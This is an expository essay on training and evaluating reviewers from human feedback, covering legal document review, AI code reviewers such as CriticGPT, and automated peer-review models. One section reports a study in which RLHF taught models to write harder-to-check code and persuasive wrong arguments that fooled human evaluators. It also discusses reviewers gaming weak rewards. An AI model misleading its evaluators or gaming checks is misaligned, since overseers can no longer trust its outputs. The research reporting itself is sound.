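About two years after the Verizon review, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reviewed the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. Two companies also ran their software on the collection. Roitblat and colleagues reasoned that software was a reasonable substitute if it agreed with the original lawyers as often as a second human team did. The human teams agreed with the original review on 76% and 72% of the documents, and with each other on 70%. The two systems agreed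 with the original review on 83% and 84%.

These percentages look better than they are. The original lawyers had marked only about 10% of the sample as relevant, so a program that rejected every document would have agreed with them 90% of the time, more than any team or system did. The figures for relevant documents are more informative:

| Reviewer | Recall, taking the original review as correct | Precision, taking the original review as correct |
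|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 49% | 20% |
| Human team B | 54% | 18% |
| System C | 46% | 27% |
| System D | 53% | 29% |

The software and the human teams found about the same number of the documents that the original lawyers had marked as relevant, and the software added fewer that those lawyers had rejected. But the human reviewers agreed with each other very little. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) calculated the overlap, which is the number of documents that both reviewers marked as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. It was 16% between each team and the original review, and 28% between the two teams.

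The comparison has several weaknesses. One of the systems had drawn on the two teams' decisions, after Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer who co-wrote the paper, had settled their disagreements. Roitblat and colleagues also point out that software adds no inconsistency, which can raise its measured agreement even when its standard is no better.

A larger problem is that nobody knew whether the original review was right. Grossman and Cormack instead measured the teams against a standard that combined the decisions the teams shared with Oot's rulings where they disagreed. Team A's recall rose from 49% to 77% and team B's from 54% to 84%. That standard favours the teams, since it counts everything they agreed on as correct. Still, the choice of standard affected the results far more than the choice between people and software.

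### The TREC comparison

Grossman and Cormack looked for a firmer standard in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009 its legal track invented a lawsuit and set seven requests for documents, to be found among 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. One request concerned document destruction and another concerned betting on football. For each request, a senior lawyer explained to the competing teams what counted as relevant, and law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. The teams could appeal against any judgement, and the senior lawyer made the final decision.

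The final judgements were the standard for grading both the teams and the first reviewers. Grossman and Cormack extrapolated the first reviewers' results to the entire collection. Across five requests, technology-assisted review had an average recall of 77%, against 59% for manual review, and a precision of 85%, against 32%. The difference in precision was highly significant, but the difference in average recall was not. The people using the software read an average of only 1.9% of the collection. On a request about financial forecasts, the software-assisted team found 87% of the relevant documents and the professional reviewers found 25%. On one about accounting rules, the law students found 80% and the software-assisted team found 67%.

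The manual reviewers' precision was low largely because relevant documents were rare. On one request, the published figures imply that only about 2,500 documents in the collection were relevant. Mislabeling about 4% of the irrelevant documents was enough to lower the law students' precision to 5%.

Four of the five software results came from a team at the University of Waterloo, which trained a classifier on its members' labels. The team spent about 118 hours on the four requests and labelled about 50,000 documents, at about three seconds each. A person looked at every document before the team submitted it. The fifth result came from H5, a company that wrote large numbers of narrow search queries instead. So the evidence for learning from labels comes from one team's work on four requests.

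That team was Cormack's own. He and Grossman say they chose two of the eleven competitors because they expected those two to make the best case for technology. The advantage in precision remained after a statistical correction for this choice. Their study is good evidence that a well-run process can beat ordinary manual review, but weak evidence of how the typical product performs.

Grossman and Cormack also asked why professional reviewers had missed 211 relevant documents on two of the requests. In one case, a reviewer had marked an email as irrelevant to the destruction of documents even though its writer expected to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. They classed 65% of the misses as plain errors, 31% as misreadings of the instructions and only 4% as open to argument. William Webber and two colleagues disputed this and concluded that relevance is inherently fuzzy, according to e-Discovery Team's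 *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012).

Grossman and Cormack's 4% is probably too low. They did the classifying themselves and looked only at documents that both a competing team and the senior lawyer had called relevant, which left out many doubtful cases. Their later figures also suggest real differences of opinion. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) lists overlaps of 16% to 35% between different professional reviewers, but 60% to 81% when a state archivist judged the same documents twice. The collections differed, so the comparison is rough.

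Unlike the divided referees in the 60/40 example, lawyers who disagree can turn to the senior lawyer responsible for the case, who decides what counts as relevant. In the 2008 round of TREC, the teams appealed 966 of 13,339 judgements, and the senior lawyers sided with them about 80% of the time.

### What the courts accepted

Under American procedure, a lawyer must certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response is complete and correct, and the cost should be proportionate to the case. The search need not be perfect, so software had to be only about as good as the accepted practice, which studies had shown to be unreliable.

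In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck of the federal court in Manhattan wrote that "computer-assisted review is an available tool" and that parties should seriously consider it in cases with large volumes of data. Citing Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article, he described the goal as higher recall and precision than another method, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), an article from the law firm Winston Taylor, treats that decision and Peck's ruling in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) as the turning point. It adds that at the end of 2025 no court had declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents are relevant.

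In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in northern California, LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 search strings and then use aiR, a language-model tool from the software company Relativity, to identify the relevant documents among those that remained. The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to run the tool on all the files. According to Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny*, Judge Laurel Beeler rejected their request on June 30, 2026, and applied the same rules as for older technology-assisted review.

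She also refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates. Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* reports that LinkedIn only had to say that it had used no training set, that the tool made the final decisions and that people checked samples of each type of result. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) explains that an opponent must first point to a specific deficiency. That is hard to do without those estimates, so the side that benefits from a good result may also control the test that makes the method trustworthy.

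### Reviewing with language models

Lawyers give a language-model tool written instructions that describe what is relevant, and the model applies them to each document, so it does not have to learn from thousands of labels. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test comparing aiR with an older Relativity classifier on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry. The test was deliberately hard. The researchers explain, in an account that Conventus Law republished, that mentioning opioids or sales was not enough to make a document relevant.

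An expert labelled 1,000 randomly chosen documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against those labels, aiR had 88% recall and 29% precision. The older classifier, working with a human team, had 64% recall and 39% precision. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron puts the team at 24 people.

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data and found that the two recall figures measured different things. The older process kept a document only if contract lawyers also judged it relevant, while aiR's choices were not filtered this way. The contract lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no process that required their approval could have found much more than 65%. With the filter applied to both, the older classifier had a recall of 64% and aiR 60%. Without it, aiR reached 88% and the older classifier 97%, although the older classifier had by then selected about three-quarters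 of the collection.

A classifier trained on just 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels did about as well as aiR. Its overlap with the expert was 36%, while aiR's was 42% on its strict setting and 28% on the loose setting that produced the headline recall. The contract lawyers' own overlap was 32%, so the classifier scored higher than the people it learned from. Goldberg found the same with his clinicians, but with only 73 relevant documents, the difference here could be chance.

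Both sides have a stake in the result. Keeling presented the Redgrave findings in *Results Are In*, on the website of the company that sells aiR, and Cormack and Grossman developed the rival method. They note that the study covers only one case, that Redgrave has kept its instructions to the model confidential, and that results from such heavily publicised litigation may not apply to an obscure dispute. It is fair to conclude that written instructions can now do roughly what a few thousand labels did.

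Price may matter more than accuracy in practice. Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) had 23 respondents who priced both review by generative AI and review by on-site lawyers, and 18 of them put the AI review in a lower price band per document. Cormack and Grossman's classifier took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparing the documents.

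### Why learning from labels was enough

In document review, a lawyer decides whether each document falls under a written request, and the next step requires only a yes or no. Leike and colleagues worried that a verdict without an explanation is as hard to check as to produce. That matters less in document review because a person can often check a verdict in seconds.

The error rate is also easy to estimate. Reviewing a collection involves hundreds of thousands of separate decisions of the same kind, so checking a sample of a few thousand gives an estimate with a known margin of error.

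Most important, Enron's employees wrote their emails years before anyone trained a classifier on them, so none of the emails was designed to get a particular score. The classifier ranks a fixed collection, and no model is trained to produce documents that it scores highly. When an irrelevant document scores too high, it rises to the top of the list, where a lawyer reads it and corrects the label. Christiano and colleagues needed the same kind of continuing feedback to keep their agents from going wrong. Relevant documents that score too low stay in the discarded pile, which is why lawyers sample it.

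By contrast, a model trained to write emails that the classifier scores as irrelevant could search for wording that no lawyer had labelled. People can adapt their writing too, but not in a collection that is already complete.

### Privilege, decisive documents and a change of theory

Privilege is harder to learn than relevance because it depends on facts outside the document. Advice from a company's lawyer may be privileged when it goes to a manager but lose that protection when an outsider receives a copy. *Generative AI For Privilege Review*, published on Mondaq, says older tools have worked less well on privilege and describes using a language-model tool on roughly 500,000 documents. A team member first spent almost two weeks working out which firms and people were on the client's side. The tool saved about 75% compared with contract lawyers reading every document, but people still had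 to check many of its decisions. The article gives no recall figure. Mistakes can lead to the loss of privilege. In 2010, a federal court counted a party's excessive production of documents as one reason to find that it had given up privilege.

Recall also counts every relevant document equally, whether it is a routine invoice or the memo that decides the case. If one such memo were among the 950,000 discarded documents in the earlier example, a random sample of 2,000 would have a 1 in 475 chance of including it. The memo may be more likely than an invoice to be discarded if its author was careful to avoid obvious words. Roitblat and colleagues conclude that discovery cannot be wholly automated because lawyers must know the evidence themselves to build an argument and answer the other side's.

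What counts as relevant can also change during a case. Lawyers may start by looking for proof that a manufacturer knew of a defect, and learn halfway through that a supplier had concealed it. Emails to the supplier that they had labelled irrelevant now matter, but the classifier will keep ranking similar ones low. The senior lawyers at TREC observed that lawyers judge relevance differently for different opponents, and at different times in the same case, and thought this ruled out complete automation. Roitblat and colleagues replied that software can reproduce any standard that lawyers apply systematically. That is true once the lawyers have supplied new labels, and the Waterloo team corrected its earlier labels as it learned more.

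Language models make it cheaper to review documents again when the theory of a case changes. Mondaq's *AI-first Discovery*, a practitioner's article, recommends running the model again on the new issue instead of reviewing the whole collection a second time. The lawyers still have to rewrite the instructions and repeat the elusion test, because they judged the first sample by the old theory.

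## Code review

Most software teams review a change before adding it to the product. The author submits a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed, and another engineer comments on it and approves or refuses it. The reviewer has to find any faults, say where they are, and explain them well enough for the author to fix them, whereas a lawyer labeling an email only has to answer yes or no. Unlike a referee with a manuscript, the reviewer can usually run the work, and some of the bugs they miss are found later.

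### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to train a reviewer with RLHF. The company relied on contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and expected them to miss more errors as the model improved. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family meant to help the contractors. It read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote a critique consisting of comments attached to quoted lines of code.

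OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. It would have been simplest to ask contractors to choose the best of several critiques of an ordinary answer, but many answers contain no serious bug, and contractors may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique has left out.

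The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on his own description of the bug. He rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

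When a bug has been inserted into code, raters can check a critique against a known fact, much as Goldberg's clinicians could with the diagnoses. Contractors agreed with each other far more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about its other qualities. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, probably because this disagreement weakened the reward model.

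Contractors insert different bugs from the ones a model makes. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught CriticGPT not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

### Finding more bugs and inventing more

A critique that lists twenty problems is more likely than one that lists two to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a problem that does not exist. Among the critics that OpenAI tested, those that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT made fewer false claims but missed more bugs, so the researchers added a search to adjust the balance.

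The search forces the model to quote a passage of code and comment on it. It samples four such comments, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and samples four continuations of each, every one beginning with a new quotation. Four rounds produce 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + b × number of quoted passages

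A larger b favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. Developers can change b without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues used a setting that gave about four comments per critique, but they did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect new ratings and train a new model for each value.

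### How CriticGPT compared with people

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 62.8% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. A contractor had already noticed each of ChatGPT's bugs, so the sample left out the ones that people tend to miss, which probably helped the human reviewers.

The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. McAleese and colleagues think one could surely find people who would beat the model. They attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and after that to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries.

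In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Raters preferred these joint critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's alone. The joint critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than unaided human ones. The contractors therefore contributed mostly by removing false claims.

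CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to write a correct program, and CriticGPT could not find the errors in the incorrect ones with a single critique. The researchers also did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help produce a better ChatGPT, which was the purpose of the project.

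### The reviewers that engineers use now

CriticGPT read short pieces of code and could not look at the rest of a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor at OpenAI, which can search all the files in a project's repository and run code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

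OpenAI accepted that this reviewer would miss some real bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. The team wants the reviewer to comment when the following quantity is large:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and that a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another ten in lost concentration and trust. If a bug would waste an hour later, a comment about it is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. A good reviewer should therefore mention a possible security hole even when unsure, but mention a spelling mistake only when fairly confident. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how serious the problem is.

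*SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested models on 350 pull requests and found that adding the full text of files made the models worse at finding problems that depended on the surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues found that access to the repository helped, but their model could choose what to look up, whereas the models in SWE-PRBench received the files as one unstructured block of text.

### What an accepted comment proves

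Developers' reactions are a continuous source of human feedback that is easy to collect, and companies use them to judge their automated reviewers. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) points out that industrial studies differ mainly in which reaction they count as evidence that a comment was useful. One example it cites is AutoCommenter, a Google tool that flags violations of the company's written guidelines. Two studies of open-source projects show how much the choice of reaction matters. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether anyone had marked the discussion of a comment as resolved.

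| Source | Reviewer | What counted as success | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's Codex | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* | Google's AutoCommenter | The comment was resolved (an estimate) | about 40% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Someone marked the discussion resolved | about 71% |
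| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% of those with a reply |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each depends on how people choose to respond. In the 239 projects that Lin and colleagues studied, CodeRabbit opened 332,693 discussions. Developers replied to only 31,073 of them, or 9%, and rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to. The rejection rate across all comments could be much lower, because a developer who agrees may fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees has a reason to write back. But developers may also have ignored most of the comments they didn't reply to.

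Developers rejected as invalid 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments about whether the code worked, for example because the bug did not exist or the comment was out of scope. When they rejected comments about the code's structure, it was more often because the suggestion did not fit the project's practices. The data end in September 2025, and the acceptance rate had been rising.

Marking a code review discussion as resolved is weak evidence that the problem was fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the programmer first reformats the line, which makes the comment look out of date, and then blocks negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version fixes the problem completely, but then someone edits a helper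 function and the code accepts zero again. Someone could have closed the discussion at any of these stages.

Alenezi also simulated such histories with small programs. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the fault remained. The programs were built to expose this problem, so the figure does not estimate how often the mistake occurs in real projects.

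Training a reviewer to get its comments accepted would bring further problems. Cynthia and colleagues found that a comment was most likely to be resolved if it included a ready-made code edit, and less likely if it was long or complex. A model rewarded for resolution would probably learn to suggest small, easy edits and avoid difficult questions about the design. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers will reject, with an F1 score of up to 76%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) They propose using the predictions to filter out bad comments. The predictor could also serve as a reward model, but its errors would then matter far more.

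### The bugs that reviewers miss

Reactions to a reviewer's comments don't show which bugs the reviewer missed. An engineer could reread a sample of approved code, as lawyers do with discarded documents, but might miss the same bugs. Researchers therefore look for bugs that were found another way.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs that open-source developers had reported and fixed, traced the faulty lines to the pull requests that introduced them, and asked automated reviewers to review those requests. Their main test contains 174 cases. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs, including nearly half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments alone could not have known how many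 bugs it missed.

A third is a low score, particularly since Pereira and colleagues had used a model to remove bugs it classified as undetectable from the code change. But they did not test OpenAI's specialised reviewer, and GPT-5.2 is no longer the company's strongest model. All the code was in Python, and more than a third of the cases came from one project. The grading also depended on language models, one of which matched the majority verdict of three expert developers on 71.7% of a sample of 60 comments. Agreement between pairs of the developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, so their verdicts were not a very reliable standard either.

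Other benchmarks use different evidence of what a reviewer should have said. *Sphinx* (2026) derives a checklist from the differences between the code an author submitted and the version the project accepted, so it includes only problems that somebody fixed before the code was accepted. *SWR-Bench* (2025) measures false alarms with pull requests in which neither the reviewers nor later fixes revealed a significant fault. It counts every comment on them as wrong, which penalizes a reviewer for finding a bug that nobody has noticed yet. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) follows reviews over several rounds of comments and revisions. The best model's F1 score was only slightly above 0.55, and some models scored lower because they were too cautious and missed many defects.

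Pereira and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers should assist people, not decide alone whether to merge a change. Their results support this for the systems they tested. Inserted bugs, later fixes and pre-merge changes all give automated reviewers more reliable evidence to learn from than opinion, but each covers only some of the problems that occur in code.

### When the programmer learns what the reviewer checks

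Human feedback can also train the model that writes the code, which rewards the model for producing whatever its reviewers approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model improves or only becomes more convincing. They asked people to judge its work before and after training.

In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write and run their own tests. After the model's training, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly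 more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder for the students to catch. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. The students therefore had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that the students looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the suite, but the evaluator could easily see what was wrong with it.

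The question-answering task produced a larger effect. The model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

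Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and described serious problems with it in an ICLR blog post. The software had cut the stories so short during training that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. Because the model could not learn to find the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, training could improve little more than the persuasiveness of the model's arguments.

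Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had not improved. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

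*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortening inputs is common and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long text. Such raters exist, but an experiment in which the model also cannot find the answer provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF.

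The programming result has held up better, though nobody has replicated it. The critics found that training had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

However, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward matched the students' judgements almost as well as the students matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from a check as weak as a hurried reviewer's. When the researchers rewarded programs for passing all the tests, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

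*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary prose. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but empty rhetoric and unverified claims also became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks.

OpenAI keeps the checks it uses in training separate from the reviewer it gives to engineers. Trębacz and colleagues explain that many false alarms are acceptable in a training check because no engineer has to read them, and that the check can use task information a deployed reviewer lacks. They also warn that a model that learns to pass the checks too well may write overly cautious or stylised code.

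In Codex, the same model writes code and reviews it, so the writer and reviewer could share blind spots, as clinicians with the same training did. To watch for this, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often the reviewer's comments were followed by code changes. The rate was 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on human-written ones, which they take to mean that the reviewer works about equally well on both. But the comparison misses any bug that the reviewer didn't mention. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer's success fell faster on Codex's code than on people's as its reasoning time was reduced.

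### Should anyone make this change?

Before checking how well a change works, an experienced reviewer may ask whether the product needs it. Suppose an engineer adds a setting that lets customers choose among six date formats. The code is correct and passes every test, but a senior colleague rejects it because the team would have to support all six formats for years and only one customer has asked for them. CriticGPT's training could not teach this judgement, because the contractors inserted bugs into answers and did not question the request itself.

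Decisions to merge or refuse a pull request are an ambiguous substitute for the missing labels. A refusal can mean that the idea was bad, that the code was bad or that the author lost interest. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.20% of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, against 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed, but people may choose to review the more promising requests. A model trained on these decisions would learn a mixture of these factors.

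Whether a change fits the system's future design is just as hard to label. The review prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* lists maintainability among the things the model should consider, along with correctness, performance and security. The model can therefore comment on maintainability, but it is hard to find out whether the comment was right. If an engineer copies a function instead of sharing it, the program works the same today, and the problem comes later, when somebody updates one copy and forgets the other. Whether that matters depends on plans the team may not have written down. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers often left a comment unresolved because they had designed the code that way on purpose.

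Human code review comments may be getting scarcer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined about 2,100 open-source repositories for AI research and development, and found that human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, both on changes with traceable AI help and on those without it.

Faults that appear months later provide evidence, but researchers have trouble using it. Pereira and colleagues kept only bugs they could trace to a single pull request. This makes the grading clear but excludes failures caused by a conflict between two reasonable changes made months apart. A reviewer looking at only one of those changes could not easily have seen the problem.

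Another possible label is whether a team later reverts a change (removes it from the product). *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports on ARCTIC, a tool that predicts what a change is meant to do and shows authors how far their code departs from it. Engineers who rated the predictions approved 90.2% of them. But teams reverted 0.33% of the changes that authors had reviewed themselves under this system, compared with the usual 0.17%. The self-reviewed changes may have differed from the rest, so the tool has not necessarily caused the higher rate.

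Reverts are also too rare to give quick feedback. A company would need about 15,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level, and it would then have to wait for the faults to appear. Counting reverts would also miss every fault that engineers repaired with new code instead.

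## Scientific peer review: models trained on reviewers' scores

A referee's mistake often never comes to light, unlike a code reviewer's, which may show up months later as a fault. But machine learning has a large public record of referees' opinions. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) posts submissions, including rejected ones, on the website OpenReview with their written reviews, scores, author replies and final decisions. Other fields publish much less of this, so researchers have trained automated referees mostly on papers about AI.

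The simplest way to train a model on such an archive is to average the referees' scores for each paper, have the model write a review that ends in a score, and reward it for coming close to the average. This needs no new labels and no reward model to predict human judgments, because the archive already contains them. But the referees scored the papers without seeing the model's reviews, so their scores can be used to check the model's score but not the quality of its criticism. Researchers therefore need another signal for the text, and they disagree about what it should be.

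Authors often revise a paper after reading its reviews. A model trained on the revised paper and the original reviews would learn to report faults that are no longer there. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) avoided this by matching each paper's first submission with its first set of scores.

### ReviewRL

In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two stages. The model first learned to imitate example reviews of ICLR 2024 papers, with the reasoning written out. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 17,900 papers from ICLR, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and several smaller conferences. For each paper, a second model wrote three questions about the paper's novelty, methods and relation to earlier work, then searched a preprint archive for answers that the reviewing model could use.

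Half of the reward came from fixed rules, mainly this one:

rating reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

Here s is the average human score, ŝ is the model's score, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the difference between them grows. The rules also penalised the model for leaving out a required part of the review.

When Zeng and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model gave nearly every paper a score of about 6. If σ is 1 (an assumed value), the formula gives that score a reward of 0.88 on a paper that averaged 5.5 and 0.01 on one that averaged 3. A large share of the papers averaged between 5 and 6, and far fewer averaged near 3, so a model could get most of the available reward without distinguishing good papers from bad ones. Zeng and colleagues removed some of the middling papers from the training data and repeated some of the extreme ones, which helped a little. The scores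 covered the whole range only when they combined this rebalancing with the imitation stage.

The other half of the reward was for the review's text. A 14-billion-parameter language model acted as the judge and compared each of the trained model's reviews with a reference review, which was either a machine-written summary of the human reviews or a summary review from an existing dataset. The trained model received 1 if the judge preferred its review and 0 otherwise. The criteria were factual accuracy, completeness, detail, comparison with related work, constructiveness and clarity.

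Zeng and colleagues tested the result on 472 papers from ICLR 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation with the average human scores from 0.34 to 0.63, while the typical error fell only from about 1.7 points to 1.6 on a ten-point scale. So the model mostly got better at putting papers in order. It was not best on every measure, though. Given two papers, it ranked them as the human reviewers had 57.9% of the time, while DeepReviewer, an earlier model that had only imitated reviews, managed 63.9%. (This measure usually counts a tie in the model's scores as a failure.)

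A different language model graded the text from 1 to 5. Reinforcement learning raised the grade for analytical depth from 3.99 to 4.18 and the grade for correct claims from 4.18 to 4.52. Training with only the rules, without the judge, produced generic reviews and none of these gains. Learning to predict referees' scores had no measurable effect on the model's criticism.

The gains in the review text are hard to interpret because no person rated the reviews. One language model rewarded the reviews in training and another graded them afterwards on much the same qualities, so both may give high marks to the same features. Such a model can rate a review as deep because it is long and detailed and uses the right technical terms. The score given to a paper can also be right for bad reasons, since a model may learn that papers with many experiments and tidy tables tend to do well.

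### Good scores and missed errors

Fang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts scores well also finds mistakes. They used 115 papers from a test set that Gurevych and Nils Dycke had built. Each paper contained one inserted logical error, such as a conclusion that no longer followed from the results. An AI reviewer passed if it listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. Among the systems tested, CycleReviewer and DeepReview had learned by imitation, and AI-Scientist-v2 was a set of prompts for a model about fifty times larger than the others. Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReviewRL because they could not get the original code.

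| System | Score alignment (1 is perfect) | Inserted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | 0.85 | 5% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 0.83 | 21% |
| ReviewRL, rebuilt | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 0.88 | 27% |

CycleReviewer's scores were about as close to the human averages as those of AI-Scientist-v2, which found ten times as many errors. The alignment figure is less impressive than it looks, because it is one minus the model's error as a fraction of the scale's nine-point width. Many papers average within a point of 5.5, and a reviewer that gave every paper 5.5 would get at least 0.89 on each of those.

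Fang and colleagues' system, ProReviewer, reads a manuscript piece by piece and keeps a log of the authors' claims, its own open questions and its notes. If the introduction contains a claim of robustness across domains, the model can record it as unverified, look up the experiments, find that they cover only one domain and change the claim's status. The model has to cite log entries for every strength and weakness in the final review.

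The reward has four parts. The model loses points for invalid steps, such as citing an entry that does not exist or finishing before it has opened every main section. It gains points for a complete review, for a score close to the human average, and for technical depth and grounding in the paper, as judged by a language model. ProReviewer and the rebuilt ReviewRL had the same base model, training stages and reward functions, so ProReviewer's advantage in finding errors probably comes from how it gathers evidence.

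These rules are a proxy for careful investigation, but they can only check that the model completed the required steps. It could open every section without understanding the argument, or write a false note and then cite it correctly. Two people audited 120 points from its reviews and found that the log supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the cited log entries were faithful to the manuscript. A common mistake was reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table. In some tests with inserted errors, the model recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review.

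ProReviewer also can't see figures, and it does not judge novelty because it has no access to other papers.

### Rewards for figures, novelty and useful advice

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, tried to reward a model for discussing exactly those two things. Commercial language models first described each paper's figures and compared the paper with similar articles. The model in training received both texts along with the manuscript. A classifier then checked each sentence of its review to see whether it concerned the figures, or the novelty, and whether it agreed with the supplied text. The reward was

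sentences that concern the subject and agree / all sentences that concern the subject

or zero if no sentence did. A review with one safe remark about novelty that agrees with the supplied assessment therefore earns the full reward, while a review that makes five good points and disagrees once earns 0.83. The reward stands in for a sound judgement of novelty, but it measures agreement with another model's opinion. A referee who knows of an older paper that the search missed would lose points for mentioning it.

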